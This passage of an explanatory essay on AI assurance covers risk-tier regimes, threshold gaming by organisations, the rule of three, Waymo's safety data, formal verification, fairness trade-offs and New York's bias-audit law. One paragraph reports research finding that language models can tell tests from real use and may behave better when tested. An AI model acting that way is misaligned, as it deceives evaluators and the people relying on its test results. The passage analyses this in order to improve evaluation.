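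The requirements do not increase above that threshold. A system that helps decide on student loans and one that helps control a dam could face the same list, and each agency decides how much testing is enough. This leaves room for judgement that a points system does not, but an outsider cannot tell from the label "high-impact" how thoroughly anyone has examined the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after determining in writing that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must track waivers and report them to the budget office. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt.

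The first ground for a waiver is easy to defend. If a system routes ambulances after an earthquake, delaying it for a month of testing could do more harm than good. Under the second ground, the agency's own officer weighs the agency's convenience against risks to other people.

| Regime | What a higher level adds | Who checks at the top | How to avoid or reduce the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | More objectives, more of them with independence | The developer's own staff, under the aviation authority | Show that a failure would be less serious |
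| Canada's directive | Expert review, human decisions, senior approval | At least two experts, then ministers | Get a lower score |
| EU high-risk rules | Duties on risk, data, records and oversight | The provider for most Annex III uses, a notified body for most products | Qualify for an Article 6 exemption |
| EU code for models with systemic risk | Evaluation by outsiders | Independent evaluators whom the company appoints | Match a safe model, or fail to find an evaluator |
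| US M-25-21 | A set of minimum practices | A reviewer inside the agency | Obtain a waiver or run a pilot |

A "high" risk level on its own therefore indicates little about how thoroughly a system was checked. Buyers of a recruitment tool that is said to meet the EU's rules for high-risk AI should ask who checked it, because it may have been the vendor.

### Do higher levels reduce harm?

It is hard to show that stricter duties make systems safer. Airliners have an excellent safety record under DO-178C and its predecessors, but they also have backup computers, trained crews and investigators who examine every crash, so it is unclear from that record how much the software levels contributed.

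Aviation also shows that an assurance level cannot fix a dangerous specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. The software met its specification, so more tests against it would not have revealed that the specification was dangerous.

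The FDA has a stricter and a lighter route to market for medical devices, so recalls can be compared between the two. The stricter route generally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. The lighter one requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls of devices that could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices had taken the lighter route and 21 the stricter one, which looks like good evidence for strict checks.

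However, far more devices take the lighter route. In 2021, Jonathan Dubin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled about 11% of devices from the lighter route and about 27% from the stricter one. The FDA sends the most dangerous devices down the stricter route, and these would probably have more problems under any rules, so the difference does not show that strict checks cause recalls.

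The same difficulty will affect any simple comparison of AI systems at different levels. If Level IV systems in Canada caused more complaints than Level I systems, the extra duties could still be working well. A better test would compare systems just above a threshold with systems just below it, since scores of 25% and 26% should mean nearly the same risk but carry different duties. Canada may eventually have data for this, because the Government of Canada's 2024 draft told departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides for systems at every level. In the EU, such a study will have to wait until the high-risk duties apply.

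### Scores just below the line

Comparing organisations on either side of a threshold works only if they do not choose which side they are on, and a sharp threshold gives them a reason to choose. French companies, for example, take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that the number of firms drops sharply at that size, evidently because many stay at 49.

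New York City requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, lets the score overrule other factors or gives it more weight than any other criterion. An employer may therefore avoid the audit by saying it gives the score and the interview equal weight, even if recruiters follow the score in practice.

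In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many used no tool the law covers, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. This is a drawback of letting organisations decide that they fall below the threshold for a requirement, since a regulator cannot measure how many are avoiding it.

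The temptation to shade answers grows with the amount of work the next level would add. In Canada, moving from Level I to Level II takes an expert's time and up to three months. Moving from Level II to Level III can take far more staff time, because a human must then make every final decision. For a system that handles 300,000 cases a year, ten minutes of an official's time per case would add up to 50,000 hours, which could wipe out the savings that justified the system. If departments do shade their answers, scores are more likely to cluster just below 51%, where Level III begins, than just below 26%, where Level II begins.

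Officials could lower a score without lying. They could describe an effect on claimants as "moderate" where a stricter colleague would have said "high", or leave a question open and take the lowest score, as the instructions tell them to. A single score near the threshold doesn't prove this, since some systems will land there by chance. An unusual cluster of scores just below the threshold would be much better evidence.

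Thresholds can also lead organizations to improve their systems. A department might drop a sensitive data source to stay at Level II, or an employer might give recruiters a real say so that the tool no longer decides. Regulators should want these changes because they lower the risk along with the score. Telling them apart from changes of wording is difficult because someone has to look at how people use the system.

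Regimes differ in whether anyone else checks a system's risk classification. Aviation authorities can challenge the safety analysis behind a software level, and a Canadian reviewer has to confirm any score at Level II or above. An EU provider that claims an Article 6 exemption makes the first judgement itself, as does a US agency that decides its system is not high-impact. These checks are weakest for systems already classified below the threshold, which is where organisations benefit from avoiding the stricter requirements.

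Regulators could make the steps between levels smaller, for example by requiring a human decision only for refusals at Level III and in all cases at Level IV, but more steps would create more thresholds to argue about. It would be easier to review a random sample of the systems that score below a threshold. If Canada reviewed one Level I system in ten, a department that understated its system's risks might be caught, while honest departments would mostly avoid the cost of a review. Reviewers would also learn how often systems are wrongly placed at Level I, which nobody is responsible for checking under the present rules.

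## How much testing a measurable claim needs

The rules for a risk level seldom specify how many tests are enough. But when a claim is about something countable, such as how often a tool makes a certain error, an assessor can calculate the minimum number. The calculation starts from the highest acceptable failure rate, which depends on the risk of the use.

Suppose the sifting tool sometimes overlooks a required qualification that an applicant has listed. A retailer that screens a million applications a year might accept 100 such errors, or 1 in 10,000. A bakery that screens 20 a year might accept 1 in 100, because it would expect one error every five years. The EU gives both uses the same risk level, but the retailer needs about 100 times as much evidence. The bakery's applicants might object, since each of them runs 100 times the risk that one of the retailer's applicants does.

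### The rule of three

To test the tool, an assessor gives it applications whose qualifications are already known and counts the errors. If the tool fails on a proportion *p* of applications, its chance of getting *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so that a tool with a failure rate of *p* or worse would rarely pass by luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

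Take logarithms of both sides, then divide by ln(1 − *p*). This is negative, so the inequality reverses:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, the bottom is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*, which is called the rule of three. This means the assessor needs enough trials to expect three failures from a tool that is only just unacceptable.

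The number of trials goes up if the tool fails during the test:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Before testing starts, the assessor has to decide how many failures to allow. An assessor who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has given the tool two chances to pass. A tool that fails 1% of the time would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

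The zero-failure test can also reject good tools. A tool that fails once in 1,000 applications is ten times better than a standard of 1 in 100 requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so being rejected. Allowing one failure in 473 trials cuts the chance of rejection to 8%. In the earlier cost calculation, this would lower *f*, the chance that a check fails a fit tool, but raise the fee.

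The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a passing tool is good. If nine in ten tools on the market failed 1% of the time and the rest never failed, about 31% of the tools that passed would be bad.

Doctors use the same arithmetic. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications in *n* operations that the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and the rule also works for subgroups. If the sifting tool handles 3,000 test applications without a failure, an assessor can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if only 60 of those applications listed foreign degrees, the failure rate for people with foreign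 degrees could be as high as 5%.

### What 271 million miles can settle

Road deaths are so rare per mile that the rule of three requires a very long test. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

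Showing that the cars are better than people takes much more driving. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate 20% below the human rate.

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
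| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The distance grows quickly as the difference shrinks. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, it is 215 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and the distance is more than enough to show that difference. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. They had only about three of these crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

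An outside study by the IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund, supports the injury result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The IIHS could do the study only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which the law does not require.

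Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a finding on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock asked for. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the company's more serious crashes. In one, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The comparison with human drivers includes this death even though the Waymo may have done nothing wrong, because it counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

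The national death rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a separate result. A good average can also hide a particular weakness. For example, Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

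Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record is consistent with this, because the company collected these miles after it had removed the human driver. It had to base that decision on other evidence, which it sets out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### Failure rates too low to test

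In some industries, the acceptable failure rate is so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of aircraft software that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. Software that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

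Fixing faults during the test does not help much, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion, after watching a program run for some time without failing, should believe there is an even chance it will run for that long again. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours.

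Someone who already had good reasons to trust the program would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record as one source of such reasons. If all eight of a developer's earlier products met the target, the chance that the next one will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, by a simple formula. A 90% chance is far too low when the target is one failure in a billion hours, and the formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

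Redundancy is another source of confidence. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 cases, and failed independently, both would fail on the same case only once in 10 billion. But experiments showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence raised confidence, but not by nearly enough.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), however, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If such a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years.

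Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any fixed numerical limit. By then, cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but it had also shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was correct.

The sifting tool is closer to these exceptions than to an aircraft. A vendor could run 3 million applications through it in a few days, enough to support a claim of at most 1 failure in a million, but somebody would have to know the right answer for each application. If an automatic marker missed one failure in five at random, the vendor could make up for it with 25% more trials, but no number of trials would reveal a kind of failure that the marker always missed.

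The limit helps explain why DO-178C sets objectives for the development and checking of aircraft software instead of requiring a number of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good practice was a reasonable way to pursue reliability, but complained that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence of how much reliability it produced.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random, independent draw from real use and that the system stays the same. AI systems often violate both assumptions. (The count must also measure the quality that people care about, which is a separate problem.)

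Unrepresentative tests can misstate a failure rate by a factor of ten. Suppose the sifting tool overlooks qualifications in 0.1% of typed applications and 10% of scanned handwritten ones. If 1% of the vendor's test applications are handwritten, the measured failure rate is 0.2%. At a warehouse where 20% of applicants write by hand, it would be 2.1%. Running more tests with the vendor's mix would only estimate the 0.2% more precisely. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so an employer needs test cases that resemble its own applications.

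An assessor who can't get a representative sample can still test each type of application separately and weight the results by how common each type is. Waymo does something similar when it adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Weighting can't make up for conditions that are missing from the data. Waymo's cities get little snow, so its results don't show how safely its cars drive in snow.

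Dependent trials make a test look bigger than it is. A vendor might take 300 real applications and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the tool always treats the ten versions alike, the vendor has 300 trials instead of 3,000, and can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000.

Failures can also be dependent once a system is in use. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A thousand cars with the same software can all stop at the same moment, which a thousand human drivers would not do. The average failure rate per mile does not show how likely this is. Where simultaneous failures would be especially harmful, an assessor should separately examine what the copies of a system share, such as servers and updates.

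After a software update, old test results may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one could be. A strict assessor would therefore start counting again after every change. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software versions, partly because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. In late 2025 it was driving almost 15 million miles a month. If it had replaced its software monthly, each version would have covered only that distance, over which human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths.

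Pooling is reasonable when changes are small and a developer reruns its earlier tests on each new version. It is much harder to defend when a vendor replaces the language model that its product runs on, even if the product keeps the same name.

The most awkward problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a language model can learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Detecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. If it does, the trials in which the model detected the test are evidence only of how it behaves when it detects one.

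If a model recognises four out of five tests and behaves better than usual in them, only 60 of 299 trials are informative, and the assessor would need about 1,500 trials to support the original claim. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The best remedy is probably to make the tests more like real use, for example by taking cases from the employer's own records and checking a random sample of the tool's decisions after it goes live. This works better for hiring errors than for dangerous abilities, because assessors should find out whether a model will help make a weapon before it is in real use.

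### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. An engineer describes both the requirement and the system mathematically, then proves that the system meets the requirement for every input the description allows. For example, the vendor of the sifting tool might prove that its software never passes an applicant's name to the part that calculates the score. The proof would cover every possible application, so there would be no failure rate to estimate.

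Proofs are hardest to get for the parts of AI systems that most need them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid other aircraft. One was that the network's rating for the advice "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Language models are vastly larger, and proving that one correctly identifies well-qualified applicants would require a mathematical definition of "well-qualified", which nobody has.

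Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses in proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, though computer checking has since made this much less likely. The more basic weakness is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. The team that verified the operating system kernel seL4 in 2009 had to assume that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler translated the code faithfully. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

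A proof also covers only the requirement as written. A correct proof that the sifting tool never receives applicants' names would not show that its decisions are fair, because the tool could still infer ethnicity from addresses and treat ethnic groups differently.

### Passing tests of the wrong requirement

Butler and Finelli wrote that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. Similarly, every number of trials in the table above depends on how somebody defines a failure. If the retailer defines one as a disagreement with its past recruiters, a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices could pass 30,000 tests without a failure, and more testing would only make the retailer more confident in the tool.

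Even a requirement that seems obviously right can be wrong in some cases. In 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. After that, an engineer might well have required cars to stay where they were after a collision. But in Arizona in November 2025, according to Understanding AI, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed with its wheel on it for more than eight minutes. Staying there would have passed any test of that requirement.

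## Claims that cannot be settled by measurement

Most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, according to the CDEI's extended roadmap. An engineer who finds such a flaw can often rewrite the requirement and test the system again. Some claims about AI are harder to fix, because nobody can observe the property, or people mean different things by it, or they agree on the facts but not on whether the result is good enough. Because of these obstacles, the CDEI warned that some subject matter is too unobservable, ambiguous and subjective to standardise with reasonable certainty. It did not define the three terms separately, but the sifting tool has an example of each.

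The employer mostly cannot tell whether the tool rejects people who would have been good at the job. It sees how its recruits perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. It could hire a few of them at random to find out, but few employers would. Future effects are also unobservable, such as whether older people will stop applying once they hear that software reads the applications.

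The claim that a hiring tool is "explainable" is ambiguous. A programmer might mean that she can trace the calculation, while a recruiter might mean that he can see which qualifications counted. A rejected applicant might want to know what to change next time, and a tool could satisfy the programmer without providing that information.

Whether a gap in pass rates is acceptable is subjective. If the tool passes 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, two people can accept both figures, agree on what the figures mean and still disagree about whether the employer should keep using the tool.

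The remedy depends on what prevents measurement from settling the claim. When a property is hard to observe, more evidence or a longer wait can help. When a term is ambiguous, an agreed definition removes the ambiguity. Neither remedy settles a subjective question, which somebody has to decide. An employer that pays for more tests to end a disagreement about values will get a more precise result, but the disagreement will remain.

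### The range of techniques

The CDEI places assurance techniques on a spectrum. Impact assessment is at one end, for effects that are uncertain, ambiguous and not yet observable. Formal verification is at the other, for properties that people can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty. The roadmap lists nine techniques, and each could answer a different question about the sifting tool:

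| Technique | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | How might the tool affect applicants? |
| Impact evaluation | How has it affected them since the employer began using it? |
| Risk assessment | Could it damage the employer's reputation? |
| Bias audit | Do its inputs or results show unfair differences between groups? |
| Compliance audit | Did the employer follow the law and its own policies? |
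| Certification | Has an independent body tested the tool against an objective standard? |
| Conformity assessment | Did the tool meet its requirements before it went on sale? |
| Performance testing | How often does it overlook a qualification? |
| Formal verification | Can an applicant's name ever reach the code that calculates the score? |

The further down the table a question is, the more likely two competent assessors are to give the same answer.

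Even the names of the techniques are ambiguous. The CDEI uses "risk assessment" for risks to the business that carries it out. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, uses the same term for the likelihood that an AI system will cause harm, including to people and society. An employer that had considered only its own risk of being sued could therefore truthfully tell job applicants that it had done a risk assessment.

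Techniques that depend on judgement can still follow a method. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, impact and risk assessments typically have five parts: identifying possible harms, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, deciding when to reassess, and reporting the results. Assessors often identify harms in a workshop, with prompts such as the worst case or deliberate misuse. The ranking depends on who does it. In Canada's process, the project team decides which risks matter most, while a process designed for the NHS uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. Given the same facts about a diagnostic tool, the two groups could rank different harms highest.

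An outside assessor cannot measure whether such a ranking is right, but can check that the workshop took place, that people likely to be affected took part and that the company did what it promised to do about the harms. The CDEI suggests assuring impact assessments this way, by checking the process and the safeguards instead of the prediction. These checks provide weaker evidence than a test result, because a well-run workshop can still miss the harm that eventually occurs.

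The CDEI's earlier division between compliance assurance and risk assurance roughly follows the same spectrum. Formal verification, compliance audits and certification compare a system with an existing standard, so they are compliance assurance. Risk assurance starts from an open question and includes impact assessments, impact evaluations and red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail.

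The CDEI thought people often confused compliance assurance with risk assurance. They used impact assessments to show compliance, which made the assessments complex and burdensome, or expected audits to settle much larger questions than an audit can. The CDEI suggested using compliance assurance for basic quality and safety problems that recur in many settings, and risk assurance for problems that depend on the setting. Knowing how much open-ended inquiry is enough takes good judgement, which the CDEI expected to be easier for large organisations with staff dedicated to it.

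Bias audits fit this division badly. The CDEI counts them as risk assurance, but an auditor who calculated a fixed statistic and compared it with a fixed limit would be doing compliance assurance. That works only if people can agree on the statistic and the limit.

### When two fair rules conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 500 are qualified, which is a *base rate* of 50%. In group B, 200 are qualified, a base rate of 20%, perhaps because fewer people in that group could get the training. The employer wants its tool to treat the groups alike, so it sets two conditions:

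- Equal precision: in both groups, 70% of the applicants who pass are qualified.
- Equal miss rate: in both groups, the tool rejects 30% of the qualified applicants.

Both conditions sound fair, and together they fix all the other numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 350 | 140 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
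| Unqualified applicants who pass | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who pass. An unqualified applicant in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B, and reprogramming the tool cannot change this as long as it meets the two conditions at these levels.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017. Call the base rate *b*, the precision *v* and the miss rate *m*. Out of *N* applicants, *bN* are qualified and the tool passes *bN*(1 − *m*) of them. At a precision of *v*, each qualified person who passes comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified people on average. Dividing the number of unqualified people who pass by the (1 − *b*)*N* unqualified applicants gives:

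false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A, this is 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 7.5%. Precision and miss rate are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. It would disappear if the base rates were equal, or if the tool never passed an unqualified applicant.

Otherwise the employer has to sacrifice either precision or a low miss rate. It could raise group B's false positive rate to 30% and keep the miss rate the same, but then only 37% of the people who passed from group B would be qualified. Or it could lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% and keep the precision the same, but the tool would then reject 82.5% of group A's qualified applicants.

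Which rate matters most depends on what an error does to people. In hiring, a false positive gives somebody an interview that leads nowhere, so many people would worry more about the miss rate. Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. There, a false positive can help to keep someone in jail. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both could be right about their figures, so measurement could not settle which rate should take priority.

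The hiring example also assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. If the employer relies on its recruiters' past ratings, and the recruiters underrated people in group B, the true base rate in that group could be well above 20%.

### Whether a test measures the quality it names

A recruiter's rating is only a stand-in for being qualified, which is a *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quality that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure supports claims about the construct it is supposed to represent. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for things like personality tests.

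Suppose a vendor says its tool scores applicants for teamwork. An employer could check whether the score predicts how colleagues rate the recruits a year later (*predictive validity*), agrees with other measures of teamwork (*convergent validity*), and is distinct from measures of other qualities (*discriminant validity*). If the score correlates with the size of an applicant's vocabulary as strongly as it does with other teamwork tests, the tool may well be measuring vocabulary.

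The same doubts apply to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords and a language model to narrow the field. A team of 29 experts then read what was left and answered a set list of questions about each paper. They found that:

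- 78% of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but 48% of the definitions were contested, as often happens with qualities like "harmlessness"
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks
- 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results

The lack of statistics is the easiest of these problems to fix. The contested definitions are more serious for a buyer. If a developer reports that its model scored 95% for harmlessness, the buyer has to find out whose definition of harm the benchmark uses before the score is of much use.

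A benchmark can also be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broad one. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, generally valid for school maths, but wanted its creators to be clearer about how far success on it shows logical reasoning in general. Models have also done much worse on similar, newly written questions, probably because their training data included some of the originals.

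The review's percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that AI companies published without peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covers. Still, the reviewers found a weakness in nearly every paper, and their moderate disagreement is unlikely to explain that.

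### Local Law 144: a measure without a pass mark

New York City requires bias audits but does not set a limit on how much bias is acceptable. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

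The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Dividing this by the rate for the most selected group gives the *impact ratio*. The city's rules include a sample audit with these figures, among others:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
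| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The auditor makes separate calculations for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. Some of these groups are tiny. In the sample, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers, but the smallest minorities may get no result.

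If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, a man is four times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example's invented data, 64% of Hispanic applicants and 38% of white applicants score above the median, so the ratio for white applicants is 0.58. The rules don't require the auditor to ask what culture fit is, whether the tool measures it or whether it has anything to do with the job, so an audit can get all the arithmetic right without addressing construct validity.

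Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. New York City's guidance confirms that employers need not take any particular action in response to an audit's results, though they must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.40 could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

The tool for groups A and B would have an impact ratio of 0.4, since it passes 50% of one group and 20% of the other. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. The tool falls below that threshold even though its precision and miss rate are the same for both groups. A New York audit would not show that these are equal, because the auditor does not have to find out who was qualified.

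### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They knew of no public register kept by the city, so they searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and one below 0.8 is enough for it to be counted. The city's sample audit has 23 ratios and would be counted because of only one, the ratio for Native American women.

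Missing data is a bigger problem. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. The city does not let auditors use software to infer it. In the city's sample, the calculations leave out 250 people. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool selected them all, it would be 1.27. With this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios in their collection could really be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

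The data in an audit may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. A vendor can pool records from many customers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. If an auditor thinks there is too little real data, the law allows test data, for which the city set no requirements. Some audits used randomly generated scores, so their results had no connection with how the tool treats anyone.

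Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the law also leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits with the same impact ratio can therefore differ greatly in depth. One auditor might calculate the ratio from the vendor's spreadsheet, while another might run the tool and check the underlying records.

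### Who is covered, and who checks

Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and just 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so these counts do not show how many broke it. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. These published ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general. The audited tools may have done well by this measure, but employers with poor results also had good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, and in either case nobody outside the company would see the audit.

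In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His office found enforcement "ineffective" and said the city handled complaints poorly and reviewed compliance inaccurately (the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, a guide for employers, 2026). The 17 instances are only possible non-compliance because the state auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

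The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to an announcement of the audit that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The law's design makes such trouble likely. The City of New York asks complainants to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who received no notice probably doesn't know a tool was involved.

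The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting, which has an interest because it conducts these audits for employers, expects stronger enforcement. But stronger enforcement would mainly produce more audits, and would not give them a pass mark or fill in the missing data.

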